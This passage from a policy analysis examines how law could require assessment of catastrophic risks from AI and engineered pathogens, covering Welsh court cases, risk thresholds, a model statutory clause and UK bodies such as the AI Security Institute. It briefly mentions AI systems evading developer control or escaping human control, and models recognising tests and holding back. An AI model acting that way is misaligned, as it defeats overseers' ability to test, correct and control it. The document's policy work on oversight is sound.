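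A duty to "take all reasonable steps" requires action, but Stokes and Smyth expect courts to treat it as softer than a duty to publish because it lets the public body choose the steps. A judge would probably intervene only if the body had acted so unreasonably that no sensible authority could have done the same, a standard that claimants rarely meet. Stokes and Smyth suggest that a published plan could make the duty stricter. Welsh public bodies must publish how they intend to meet their objectives, and a body that flagrantly departed from its own plan would have trouble calling its conduct reasonable.

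This wording works better once somebody has assessed the risks. If the assessment identified weak containment as the main danger at the virus laboratories, a court could ask what the government had done about containment. Without an assessment, neither the minister nor the judge would have much basis for deciding which steps were reasonable.

### The Welsh Act in court

In the first attempt to enforce the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* in court, a claimant argued that Neath Port Talbot council's decision to close Cymer Afan Comprehensive School breached the Act. The High Court refused permission for a full judicial review in March 2019.

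Accounts of the court's reasons differ. The BBC's *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'* quotes Mrs Justice Lambert, who did not think it arguable that the Act created more than a high-level target duty, "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". She said judicial review was not the right way to enforce such a duty. She also found that the council had complied, because the closure was consistent with its published objectives. 11KBW (2019), the barristers' chambers that represented the council, reports that the court assumed the claimant could sue and then found that the council had complied. On that account, the court did not have to decide whether anyone can enforce the Act.

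The two accounts may describe different stages of the case. 11KBW refers to a renewed hearing on 12 March 2019, which normally follows an earlier refusal on paper. Nason (2020), in *The Senedd and Administrative Justice (Part 1)*, discusses Lambert's ruling and dates the case to 30 January. No published judgment appears to settle the point. Either way, a refusal of permission carries less authority than a ruling after a full hearing, so this one does not establish that the Act can never be enforced.

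Later claimants have not done better. In June 2022 Mrs Justice Steyn refused permission to challenge the closure of another Welsh school and rejected an argument based on the 2015 Act, according to Powys County Council's *Llanfihangel Rhydithon C.P. School and Judicial Review* (2022). The council was the defendant, and its statement does not give her reasoning on the Act.

A court has enforced a more specific requirement against the council that won the Cymer Afan case. Neath Port Talbot planned to replace three English-medium primary schools with one larger school. Parents who support Welsh-medium education challenged the plan in court, and the judge quashed it because the council had failed to assess the effect on nearby Welsh-medium schools, as Landmark Chambers' *High Court quashes plan for new "super-school" for failing to assess impact* explains. The judgment, *R (RhAG) v. Neath Port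 Talbot CBC* (2022), mentions the 2015 Act as one of several laws that promote the Welsh language. The claimants could point to one effect that the council had not studied, and an omission like that is much easier to prove than a general failure to think about the future.

Stokes and Smyth argue that judges should not treat the whole Welsh Act as unenforceable. A public body that never published any objectives would clearly break it, and nothing in the Act prevents courts from hearing cases about it. But these arguments concern cases that have not happened yet. Stokes and Smyth also suggest that the Act may have more influence through reports and political pressure than through litigation.

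Nason reports that in the Cymer Afan case the claimant's barrister called the Act "particularly badly drafted" and the defence found part of it hard to follow. She recommends two tests from Lord Thomas, a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales. First, a duty should be precise enough for an enforcement body to decide, on objective evidence, whether someone has complied. Second, the drafter should consider who that body should be, which could be a court, a tribunal, an ombudsman or a commissioner with stronger powers. A duty to "publish an assessment of the risk from engineered pathogens by 31 March" passes the first test, unlike a duty to "act as a guardian of future generations".

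### A duty owed to nobody in particular

Lambert objected, among other things, that the Welsh Act's duty applied to a class and not to individuals. A duty to assess existential risk would be more open to this objection, because most of the people it protected would not yet have been born.

The objection is less serious than it looks. A claimant in a judicial review needs a sufficient interest in the matter but does not have to be the victim, and courts often accept campaign groups. In the Environment Act case, the judges examined the minister's compliance in detail even though the duty protected the environment in general. Campaigners have also won a case of this type. Keating reports in *Unlawful* that the High Court ruled the UK government's climate plans in breach of the Climate Change Act, after campaigners argued that ministers had not properly considered the risk of missing their targets.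 Climate change harms people who are not yet born, and no claimant could show that the missed target would harm them in particular.

These laws specify what ministers must produce or consult, whereas the Welsh Act mostly states general aims. This suggests vagueness was a bigger problem in the Cymer Afan case than the lack of an identifiable victim, although Lambert mentioned both. Sales likewise thought the equality duty was more than a target duty, even though it covers almost everything a public body does.

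A drafter could remove the remaining doubt by stating who may go to court. Lord Bird's bill did so for its well-being duties, and a new law could give the commissioner the same right to go to court over a missing or late assessment. Making publication a separate duty would also help. Courts in England and Wales must usually refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the mistake, and a minister could often say that they would have funded the project anyway. That argument would be much weaker if the claimant only wanted the missing report.

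### How much harm the duty should cover

The American Act of 2022 defines these risks broadly, without specifying a number of deaths. It defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale. Its definition of "threats" also includes the systemic failure of critical infrastructure. These definitions avoid an argument about whether 8% or 10% of humanity would have to die for a risk to qualify, but leave the assessor to decide what counts as a significant setback.

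California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced AI models, also uses the word "catastrophic" but sets a much lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Ten per cent of humanity is about 16 million times as many people as 50.

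The National Risk Register measures harm to the UK. Its top band for deaths, also called "catastrophic", starts at just over 1,000. The register also scores economic damage and disruption, so an event with fewer deaths can still have a high overall score.

The table applies the five thresholds to some invented cases.

| Case | Human extinction | 10% of humanity | US Act | SB 53 | UK register (deaths only) |
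|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model gives expert help with a pathogen that kills 300 people in Britain | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| An AI system attacks a power grid unsupervised; 20 people die and property damage is $2 billion | No | No | Arguable, if critical infrastructure fails | Yes | No |
| A flood kills 1,500 people in Britain | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| A pathogen engineered without AI kills 8% of humanity, including many in Britain | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
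| A supervolcano kills a billion people, including many in Britain | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A regime uses AI to take permanent control of the world, with few deaths | No | Only if "comparable damage" counts | Probably | Probably not | No |
| An AI system escapes human control and kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A duty limited to extinction would be too narrow. It would exclude catastrophes short of extinction, and a minister who thought extinction impossible could report very little. The register's threshold is too low, since an assessor could fill the report with floods and heatwaves, as a minister could have done under clause 16 of Lord Bird's bill. SB 53's definition suits a law about the conduct of AI companies, but it would not cover an engineered pandemic that did not involve AI.

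For a commissioner, a threshold of 10% of humanity killed "or comparable lasting damage" is probably the best starting point. It covers the AI dictatorship and leaves ordinary emergencies to the officials who already plan for them. The commissioner should still study smaller events as evidence. A pathogen that killed 300 people would be far below the threshold, but if someone had used an AI model to help make it, the commissioner should raise the estimated chance of a much worse attack.

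These figures don't specify how likely an event has to be. SB 53 covers only foreseeable and material risks, while the American Act calls for a list that includes even very unlikely threats. A minimum probability of, say, 1 in 10,000 a year would keep the report short, but for AI nobody can show whether the risk is above or below that level. The assessor could instead include any risk for which experts can describe a credible sequence of events leading to the harm.

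### A model clause

The clause below is an illustration and does not come from any existing law or bill. "The assessor" means whoever holds the duty, whether a commissioner, a minister or another body.

1. The assessor must assess the risk that a new technology will, within the next 30 years, cause human extinction, kill at least 10% of the world's population, or cause lasting worldwide damage of comparable seriousness.
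2. New technologies include artificial intelligence, engineered biological agents, and any other technology for which experts can describe a credible way of causing such harm.
3. The assessor must publish an assessment within 12 months of this section coming into force and at least every two years afterwards. If new evidence could substantially change the conclusions, the assessor must publish an update within 90 days of learning of it.
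4. Each assessment must list the kinds and sizes of project that could substantially affect these risks. Before committing public money to a listed project, a public body must assess the project's effect on the risks and publish the result.
5. Every assessment under this section must use the best available evidence, including evidence from experts independent of the technology's developers. Its author must take reasonable steps to obtain important missing evidence and state what is still missing.
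6. The written record must give likelihood and harm separately, as ranges where necessary, and explain the main assumptions and disagreements. The author may leave out details that would help someone cause harm, but must say so.
7. Within five years, an independent reviewer must report to Parliament on whether the assessments have changed any decisions and whether this section should continue.

Paragraph 1 uses the American 30-year period, which is long enough to include technologies that do not exist yet. The cycle is two years, rather than the American ten, because AI and biotechnology can change a great deal in a decade. The 90-day rule deals with sudden changes, but it relies on the assessor to recognise important evidence.

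The list in paragraph 4 keeps ordinary roads and hospitals out of the duty, which answers the earlier objection about delay. But a project outside the list needs no assessment, however dangerous it turns out to be. Paragraph 5 expressly includes the *Bridges* duty to find missing information, so nobody has to argue about whether the equality cases apply.

### The clause applied to an AI computing centre

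Suppose the government wants to spend £2 billion on a computing centre where companies and universities can train AI models. The assessor's list includes publicly funded AI computing centres of this size.

In a weak version of the clause, paragraph 4 says only that the public body "may consider" the project's effect on the risks. Officials brief the minister on jobs, electricity, cost and scientific benefits, and nobody mentions catastrophic risk. The minister approves the money. A campaign group then asks for a judicial review. Because the minister was free to leave the subject out, the group would have to show that leaving it out was irrational, and it would almost certainly lose.

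Under the draft wording, the department must first publish an assessment. Suppose, using invented figures, that the centre would add 0.5% to the world's computing capacity for AI, and that experts estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe killing 800 million people in the next ten years.

- If the risk rises in proportion to computing capacity, the centre adds 0.5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 200,000.
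- Multiplied by 800 million deaths, that is an average of 4,000 deaths over the ten years.
- If there is a 90% chance that somebody else would have bought the same chips and used them in the same way, the centre's own contribution falls to an average of 400 deaths.
- If the experts' figure could be ten times too high or too low, the range is 40 to 4,000 deaths.

The first step is the weakest, because nobody knows whether the risk grows in proportion to computing capacity. The centre might also reduce the risk if researchers used it to test models for dangerous behaviour. The calculation is therefore too uncertain to settle whether the minister should build the centre, but it shows which facts matter most. The department would need to find out who will use the centre, what they will train there, whether thieves could copy the models, and whether staff can stop a dangerous training run.

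In response, the minister could reserve part of the centre for safety research, require tests before the largest training runs and pay for better security. If these conditions cost £40 million, they would add 2% to the budget. The minister could also approve the centre without any of them, as long as the department had published a proper assessment. A court could stop the spending if the assessment were missing or left out something paragraph 6 requires, but it would not decide whether 400 expected deaths were too many.

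"Due regard" would fall between the two. The minister would have to consider the risk seriously before approving the money, and might have to ask for missing information, but could do this in a confidential briefing. A claimant would learn what the minister had considered only by going to court, and would have to act quickly. According to the barristers' chambers 9 Park Place (2026), the judge in a 2026 case about a different due-regard duty refused permission on every ground and would also have been inclined to withhold a remedy because of the delay.

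Paragraph 4 covers only public spending, so even the strong version would not apply if a technology company built an identical centre with its own money. The assessor could still examine private centres in the general assessment under paragraph 1, but the clause gives nobody the power to demand a company's test results.

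## Should the commissioner, a minister or another body hold the duty?

No single office is well suited to all of this work, so it is probably best to divide it. An independent expert body would assess the risks, a minister would decide what to do about them and explain the decision, and a future-generations commissioner would check whether the assessment had left anything out. The UK already handles climate risk in roughly this way. In a country with no suitable expert body, the commissioner could hold the duty to assess, but only with enough money to pay outside scientists for most of the research.

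### Eight possible bodies in New Zealand

Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, compared eight New Zealand bodies that might take responsibility for extreme risks. They looked for seven features. The body should be:

- anticipatory, so that it looks for dangers before they occur
- central, so that it can collect information from across government and compare risks
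- coordinating, so that departments work together
- apolitical, so that elections do not set its priorities
- transparent, so that outsiders can check its work
- adaptive, so that its methods change as technology does
- accountable, so that somebody in particular answers for the risk.

The table summarises their comparison.

| Body | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk team in the prime minister's department | Already exists and is close to the prime minister | Secretive; politicians could use it for their own ends |
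| Parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks | Could have all seven features by design | Outside the core of government, which could ignore its advice |
| Parliamentary select committee | A lasting part of Parliament that can hold inquiries | Inherently political |
| Independent commission, like the Climate Change Commission | Independent advice and a clear legal mandate | Not central enough; government could ignore it |
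| Team under the chief science adviser | Specialist skills that every ministry could use | Work may stop when the adviser or the government changes |
| Ministry for the future | Could bring many experts together | Its minister would probably constrain its advice |
| Auditor-General | Already exists, is apolitical and reports to Parliament | Risk would be one function among many |
| Futures advisers in every ministry | Uses the expertise each ministry already has | Familiar issues could crowd out new risks |

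Boyd and Wilson preferred the parliamentary commissioner because Parliament could design a new office around the seven features, without practices inherited from older work. The commissioner would answer to Parliament and work only on extreme risks. They also wanted guaranteed funding, a leader who understands these risks, and a select committee to work alongside the office.

They admit that governments could ignore the commissioner's advice, and say this sometimes happens to New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment. A duty to respond would require ministers to explain why they rejected the advice, but would not require them to follow it.

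The comparison supports a commissioner less strongly than it first appears to. Boyd and Wilson judged several of the other bodies on how they work now, but judged the commissioner, which did not exist, on how well it could work if Parliament designed it properly. They marked down an independent commission for not being central enough, although a commissioner would also be outside the core of government. They accept that other structures could work if Parliament designed them for the purpose.

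Boyd and Wilson's commissioner would also work only on extreme risks, unlike a commissioner for future generations. They worried that an Auditor-General with many other functions would give these risks too little attention. The same could happen with a future-generations commissioner who also works on transport, health and housing. Boyd and Wilson searched the Welsh commissioner's website in 2021 and found only three documents containing the word "catastrophic" and none containing "existential".

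Boyd and Wilson have since become less attached to one design. In 2025 they listed a chief risk officer and a parliamentary commissioner as alternatives. In *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing* (2026), they again offered both, this time as a "third line of defence" to help ensure that officials had covered every risk to the country. By then the government had published a national risk register listing 14 hazards and 11 security threats, including disruption from AI and biotechnology. Publishing the register weakens the 2021 objection that the prime minister's department was too secretive, although Boyd and Wilson complain that the public register contains no likelihoods or worked scenarios.

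### The case for and against a minister

Lord Bird's clause 16 and the American Act both made a minister responsible for the assessment, which has good reasons behind it. If an assessment found weak containment at the ten virus laboratories in the earlier example, the minister could pay for improvements and order officials to investigate. The minister could also read secret intelligence about who might try to steal a virus. A commissioner could recommend the improvements but might never see the intelligence.

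A minister would be judging the government's own preparations, and an honest report might be embarrassing. Getting money would also be difficult. The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) includes evidence from Sir Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, who thought that even a minister dedicated to resilience would fail, because no such minister would have the rank to make the chancellor and the prime minister spend money on something that is not happening instead of something that is.

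There is less evidence that ministers interfere with the assessments themselves. British officials write the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified document behind the public National Risk Register, and ministers then approve it. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office team responsible for it, told the Lords committee that the process was "pleasingly free of any sense of political interference". He had an interest in defending his team's work, but the committee itself complained that ministers were not involved enough. In July 2019, about six months before Covid-19 reached Britain, the government suspended the ministerial group that oversaw this work.

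The harm from secrecy was more obvious. The committee read the less secret version of the assessment and concluded that much of it should be public. Some of the agencies responsible for checking the work on natural hazards lacked the security clearance to review all of it. In 2017 the public register projected 100 deaths from a new infectious disease and far more from an influenza pandemic. If outside scientists had been able to examine the reasoning, they might have asked why a new virus could not spread as widely as influenza.

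### Chief risk officers and the three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often organise risk management into three "lines of defence". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, has proposed the same model for government. For the ten virus laboratories, it might work as follows:

- **First line:** the laboratories and the department that funds them manage the risk from day to day.
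- **Second line:** a chief risk officer sets the method for assessing risks, questions the department's figures and compares them with those of other departments.
- **Third line:** an auditor or another independent body checks whether the first two lines are working and reports to Parliament.

A chief risk officer inside government could see secret information and advise ministers before they set budgets. The officer could also press ministers to state how much risk they are willing to accept. According to PreventionWeb's *Government resilience*, a summary of a report by the UK's public spending auditor, the government had not stated this for the extreme weather risks the auditor examined. But a minister who disliked the officer's conclusions might be able to keep them private or replace the officer.

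People also use the title "chief risk officer" for different jobs. In a company, the officer normally belongs to the second line, but Boyd and Wilson place theirs in the third. The Lords committee wanted its officer to set resilience standards and audit whether departments met them. An officer with both jobs would be reluctant to report that their own standards were poor. A law creating the post would need to specify which line the officer belongs to and who can dismiss them.

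### Using an auditor

Peter Gluckman, a former chief science adviser in New Zealand, and Anne Bardsley wanted the Auditor-General to oversee risk assessment. Auditors are good at checking whether a department has followed its own plan and whether its spending has achieved anything. In the UK, the National Audit Office's *Government resilience* (2023) examined how central government manages extreme weather, which accounts for eight of the 89 risks in the National Risk Register.

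Auditors have much less experience of estimating the chance of something that has never happened. An auditor who wrote the assessment of engineered pandemics also could not check it independently later. The audit office is therefore better suited to checking the assessment than to writing it.

*Protecting the interests of future generations* (Anderson, 2018) describes Canada's Commissioner of the Environment and Sustainable Development, who works inside the Auditor General's office and mainly carries out audits. A future-generations commissioner on this model could examine another body's assessment of technological risk without employing dozens of scientists.

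### The Lords committee's proposal and what followed

The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, outside any government department and led by the chief risk officer. The office would analyse how well prepared the UK was, commission research and audit each department. Ministers would sign off annual reports on their preparations, which Parliament would debate, and a new joint committee of both Houses would examine the government's planning. The office would have done much of the work of a commissioner with a duty to assess, but without any special responsibility for future generations.

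In its reply, the UK Government neither accepted nor rejected the idea. It said that the office and the chief risk officer "will fold into a wider program of reform". In Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a minister pointed to a new resilience directorate and a new crisis unit. Both were in the Cabinet Office, so they were close to decision-makers but not independent of them.

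The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later made a similar recommendation. In *Chairs statement M1* (2024), Heather Hallett called for a single independent statutory body to advise the government on preparing for emergencies, and described this as the most important of her ten recommendations. The body would also advise the devolved governments, according to the recommendation as given in the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* response.

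Markson (2025) explained in *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* that ministers avoided committing to the new body when they replied in January 2025. Hallett raised the recommendation again in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), where she also criticised the practice of putting one department in charge of each emergency. A lead department has limited ability to oversee the others, which would be a serious weakness in a catastrophe that affected health, food and power at once.

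Most of the changes since then have been within government. In July 2024 the prime minister set up a ministerial committee on resilience, which the UK Government describes as the single committee overseeing medium- and long-term work. The committee deals with the earlier lack of ministerial attention but is not an independent check. The UK Government also says it has brought more outside challenge into the national risk assessment.

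The UK Government (2026) reports that it has introduced five chief resilience officers, but they are part of a programme for local emergency partnerships. The UK does not yet appear to have a national chief risk officer or an independent statutory body. The government has asked for views on its coming review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the main law on emergency planning. That review would give Parliament a chance to create either.

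### How the Climate Change Act divides the work

Under the Climate Change Act 2008, an independent committee and a minister each do part of the work:

1. The Climate Change Committee advises on the risks to the UK from climate change. It must give its advice at least six months before the government's own assessment is due, and must publish it.
2. The Secretary of State must take the advice into account and lay a risk assessment before Parliament at least every five years.
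3. The government then sets out its objectives and policies for adapting to those risks.
4. The committee reports to Parliament every two years on whether the government is carrying out its adaptation programme.
5. The Secretary of State must lay a response to the points the committee raises, normally by 15 October of the same year.

The UK and devolved governments jointly appoint the committee's members and can give it directions about its work, but not about the content of its advice. If a minister's assessment played down a risk, anyone could compare it with what the committee had published.

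The minister presents the assessment to Parliament, so cannot treat the result as somebody else's opinion. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, gave the Lords committee a similar reason for involving ministers. He thought officials should do the analysis separately, but ministers must take responsibility for the priorities they set.

This arrangement can expose poor planning without correcting it, as the dispute over the third national adaptation programme showed. The division of work may also be harder to copy for new technologies, because much of the evidence about engineered pathogens and AI is secret or belongs to companies, while most climate science is public.

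### Applying the same division to new technologies

The table assigns each task in the same way, using the ten virus laboratories as an example.

| Task | Who would do it | What they would do about the laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Expert committee, with suggestions from the commissioner | Notice that the planned experiments could make viruses spread more easily |
| Assessing | Expert committee | Estimate the chance of an escape and the harm it would do |
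| Deciding | Minister | Fund, change or cancel the laboratories |
| Acting | Departments, regulators and the laboratories | Improve containment and prepare for an outbreak |
| Reporting | Expert committee and minister | Publish the findings and the minister's response |
| Scrutiny | Parliament, the auditor and the commissioner | Check what the assessment omitted and whether promised changes happened |

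The expert committee would be "the assessor" in the model clause. The minister should have to adopt the committee's assessment or give reasons for each change, rather than write a second assessment as under the Climate Change Act.

Suppose the committee reaches the earlier figure of 8,000 deaths a year on average, but the minister's officials think a pandemic is ten times less likely, which would make the average 800. The minister could rely on the lower figure but would have to explain the difference, and outside scientists could judge the explanation.

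The commissioner would have the smaller but still important job of checking the committee's assessments. A committee of virus specialists might overlook AI, and one that counts only deaths among living people would give no extra weight to extinction. The law could require the commissioner to publish an opinion on each assessment, and allow the commissioner to refer a missing risk to the committee, which would have to study it or explain why not. A few staff could do this because they would not need to build their own pandemic model.

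An expert committee has weaknesses too. Relatively few people understand the most advanced AI systems, and many of them work, or used to work, for the companies that build those systems. Ministers might also appoint only people who share their views. Several governments jointly appoint the members of the Climate Change Committee, which reduces that danger. A country without devolved governments could require a parliamentary committee to approve the members.

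Parliament's own scrutiny needs proper resources. When Anderson described Finland's Committee for the Future in 2018, it had 17 members and only three staff. A former vice-chair said ambitious politicians often did not consider the committee important enough to spend time on.

For a small country, having both a new expert committee and a new commissioner may cost too much. The commissioner could then hold the duty to assess the risks but pay a university or research institute to do the work, as the American government did with RAND. Somebody else would have to scrutinise the assessment, because the commissioner would be a poor judge of work their own office had commissioned.

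### Why the Israeli and Hungarian offices did not last

The body that assesses these risks will sometimes have to criticise the people who control its budget and legal powers. Israel and Hungary both gave their future-generations offices considerable independence, but neither office kept it.

Israel's commission had no protection against a vacancy. Its only commissioner finished his term in 2006, and nobody replaced him. Anderson dates the commission's closure to 2007 and gives funding as the likely reason. Leaving a post empty has much the same effect as abolishing it, but it attracts less attention because parliament does not have to vote.

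A law could reduce this danger by setting a deadline for each appointment and keeping the old commissioner in office until the new one starts. Parliament could also fix the budget for several years at a time. It could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly.

Hungary's ombudsman had a stronger legal position, since his job was to safeguard constitutional rights. He also won a court case against the defence ministry over a planned military radar station. The Fidesz party won the 2010 election overwhelmingly and rewrote the constitution the following year. In January 2012 a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights replaced the ombudsman and two other commissioners, and one of the new commissioner's deputies took over the work on future generations. Anderson reports that the deputy had fewer staff than the ombudsman and more individual complaints to sort through, and that many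 people considered him less independent.

Requiring a two-thirds majority to abolish the office would not have saved it, because Fidesz and its allies held more than two-thirds of the seats. The ombudsman had no guarantee that his staff and budget would survive a merger. A law could provide one by transferring the duty to assess, with at least the same funding, to any successor office, but a government with such a large majority could repeal that too.

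The office also lacked the support of the party that took power, and a law cannot create that support. Anderson discusses a report by an international commission on long-term policy, which considered cross-party support vital for independent agencies. Anderson sees a dilemma here, because an office that depends on agreement between the parties may avoid many of the most important questions.

He also warns that people can take "the interests of future generations" to mean very different things, from economic growth to restrictions on abortion. The Hungarian deputy, for example, took up the use of human embryos in product testing. This range of interpretations is another reason to name particular risks in the duty.

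Dividing the work would provide some further protection. A government that wanted to suppress an assessment would have to contend with the expert committee, the commissioner and a parliamentary committee, and each could publicise an attack on the others.

### What a Welsh or Scottish commissioner could not do

The Welsh and Scottish parliaments cannot normally make laws about subjects reserved to the UK Parliament, including defence, foreign affairs and national security. They therefore could not give a commissioner power over the intelligence agencies, export controls or treaties on dangerous technologies.

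AI is not a separate item on either list of reserved subjects, but the lists include several areas of law that a government might use to control AI companies, such as internet services, data protection, competition and product safety. A Welsh or Scottish commissioner could examine how a hospital or council uses AI, but could not license the company that built the system or order it to stop a dangerous training run.

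The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is part of a UK government department, so the Welsh commissioner could ask to see its findings but could not use section 20 of the Welsh Act to review its work. The commissioner would face a similar limit with a virus laboratory at a Welsh health board, because health and safety at work is a reserved subject and the inspectors who check containment work for a UK body.

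Wales and Scotland control many of the services that would respond to a catastrophe, including hospitals and much emergency planning. Either parliament could probably require a commissioner to assess how an engineered pandemic or an AI-assisted cyberattack would affect those services. Courts consider a law's purpose when deciding whether it relates to a reserved subject, so a duty to study the effects on Welsh hospitals would be legally safer than a duty to assess national security threats in general.

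The commissioner would still depend on information from the UK government. The Lords committee called the government's engagement with the devolved administrations "superficial and ad-hoc", particularly on reserved subjects. Without access to the classified risk assessment, a commissioner might know that an attack on the power grid was possible but not how likely the government thought it was.

A UK-wide expert committee would solve part of this problem, since it could advise all four governments, as the Climate Change Committee does. If its members had security clearance, they could read the classified evidence and give the Welsh commissioner a version that was safe to share. The commissioner could then ask Welsh ministers whether hospitals and food supplies were ready for the risks the committee described, without having to test AI models or investigate laboratories in England.

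## What evidence and powers would be needed to assess risks from AI?

To find out whether an advanced AI model is dangerous, an assessor needs access to the model, people who know how to test it and, for some subjects, secret information. A future-generations commissioner has none of these, and supplying them would mean building a second AI Security Institute (AISI). A commissioner could more realistically check other people's assessments. New laws in the United States and Europe require AI companies to report more, but much of that evidence goes to foreign regulators, and AISI still depends on companies cooperating voluntarily.

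### What a small office would lack

Suppose a commissioner wants to know whether a new AI model could help someone modify a virus. Questioning the public version would reveal little, because the developer will have trained it to refuse and added filters. A determined user might get round those safeguards, so a tester needs a version without them. Virologists must then judge whether the model's answers would work in a laboratory, and intelligence officers may know who is trying to use them.

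An inexpert assessment could be worse than none. A dangerous model can look harmless if the tester gives it too little time or the wrong software tools. The commissioner would then publish a reassuring result with official authority, and ministers might become less cautious.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff and had a budget of about £66 million a year before its latest increase. In October 2026 the UK government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Welsh commissioner has had about 30 staff and a grant of under £2 million a year.

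The Welsh office's expertise is in foresight, which *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity* (Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo, 2025) describes as preparing for several possible futures rather than trying to predict one. The office helps ministers with their future trends report through Hwb Dyfodol, a network for long-term thinking (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, *Cymru Can The Long View*, 2026). Foresight could help a health board plan for an engineered pandemic, but it can't show whether a particular AI model makes one more likely.

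The objection is right about testing, but a commissioner can get a risk assessed without doing the science. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *a year of impact powering change* reports that every public services board in Wales is now carrying out the climate risk assessment that Walker recommended in 2025, up from half before. This is the office's own account, and some boards might have started anyway. Evidence on climate is also easier to get than evidence on AI.

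People who don't test AI can also find serious gaps in how a country manages it. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has at most 12 members, all politicians. During its 14-month inquiry into AI, it appointed one specialist adviser, read more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. The inquiry produced a detailed account of what regulators cannot do, but the same method could not have established whether a particular model was dangerous.

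Even an office that only checks other people's work would need one or two people who have tested AI models themselves. If an assessment reported that a model had failed to complete a cyberattack in ten attempts, an experienced tester would ask how long the model had, which tools it could use, and whether it had recognised the test and held back. A general policy adviser might take the result as good news without asking these questions.

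### What AISI can and cannot do

AISI tests models for dangerous abilities, often before release, and tells developers about weaknesses in their safeguards. A minister told the House of Lords that it had tested more than 30 models by January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The minister credited close collaboration with the companies and thought that collaboration was the best way to proceed.

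The companies can end that collaboration. AISI has no statutory power and developers deal with it voluntarily, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Other regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop the release of one that poses an unacceptable risk. If AISI discovered a week before a launch that a model could help design a pathogen, it could warn the company and ministers but could not order a delay.

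The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. It praised AISI's technical ability but found that AISI was disconnected from any regulator that could act on its test results, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

A foreign government can also cut off access. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using the most advanced AI models. By 12 October 2026, AISI had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A commissioner relying on AISI during the block would have had no independent British evidence on the newest American models. British law could not have overridden the block, although Parliament could forbid the sale of untested models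 in the UK.

Voluntary testing has advantages. A company may be more open with scientists who cannot fine it, and AISI can change its tests without waiting for new regulations. In a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a member of the previous government praised AISI and opposed a single AI regulator. He wanted existing regulators to apply common principles and weigh the risks against growth and innovation. That might work for an AI system that sorts job applications, but it is less clear which existing regulator would deal with a model that escaped its developer's control.

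### The Joint Committee's proposal

In September 2026 the committee called for an AI Bill and a single, independent statutory oversight body. The body would monitor AI harms, write codes of practice, set transparency rules and punish companies that broke them. It could also take systems off the market, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

The bill would impose heavier duties for riskier AI systems and require approval before anyone could supply or use one that poses a high risk to human rights. Developers would have to investigate the risks of their systems. At present the law mostly applies to the hospital, employer or police force that uses an AI system, even if only the developer could have prevented the harm.

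The committee comes close to addressing existential risk in one recommendation, which would prohibit the development of very powerful AI systems that risk "widespread and very serious harm", including those able to evade human control. It would settle the exact list of prohibitions after a public consultation. Somebody would then have to decide whether a system that does not exist yet carries such a risk, and this duty would require a very similar assessment.

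Some regulators who gave evidence to the committee did not think the law was the main problem. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, did not consider the privacy problems "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 British regulators deal with some aspect of AI, and that several warned new powers would achieve little without more money and closer cooperation. A new body would have to compete with AISI and the AI companies for the same few specialists.

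The government had two months to reply to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). In October, before the deadline, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary". He said the government would consider using a cybersecurity bill already in Parliament to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his announcement included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She also warned that the reporting rules might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as hospitals and power companies.

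A second parliamentary committee made a related proposal in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to examine models and stop unsafe development. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that the committee wanted ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the limits. Keeping AISI separate from the regulator would preserve some of the trust that voluntary testing depends on.

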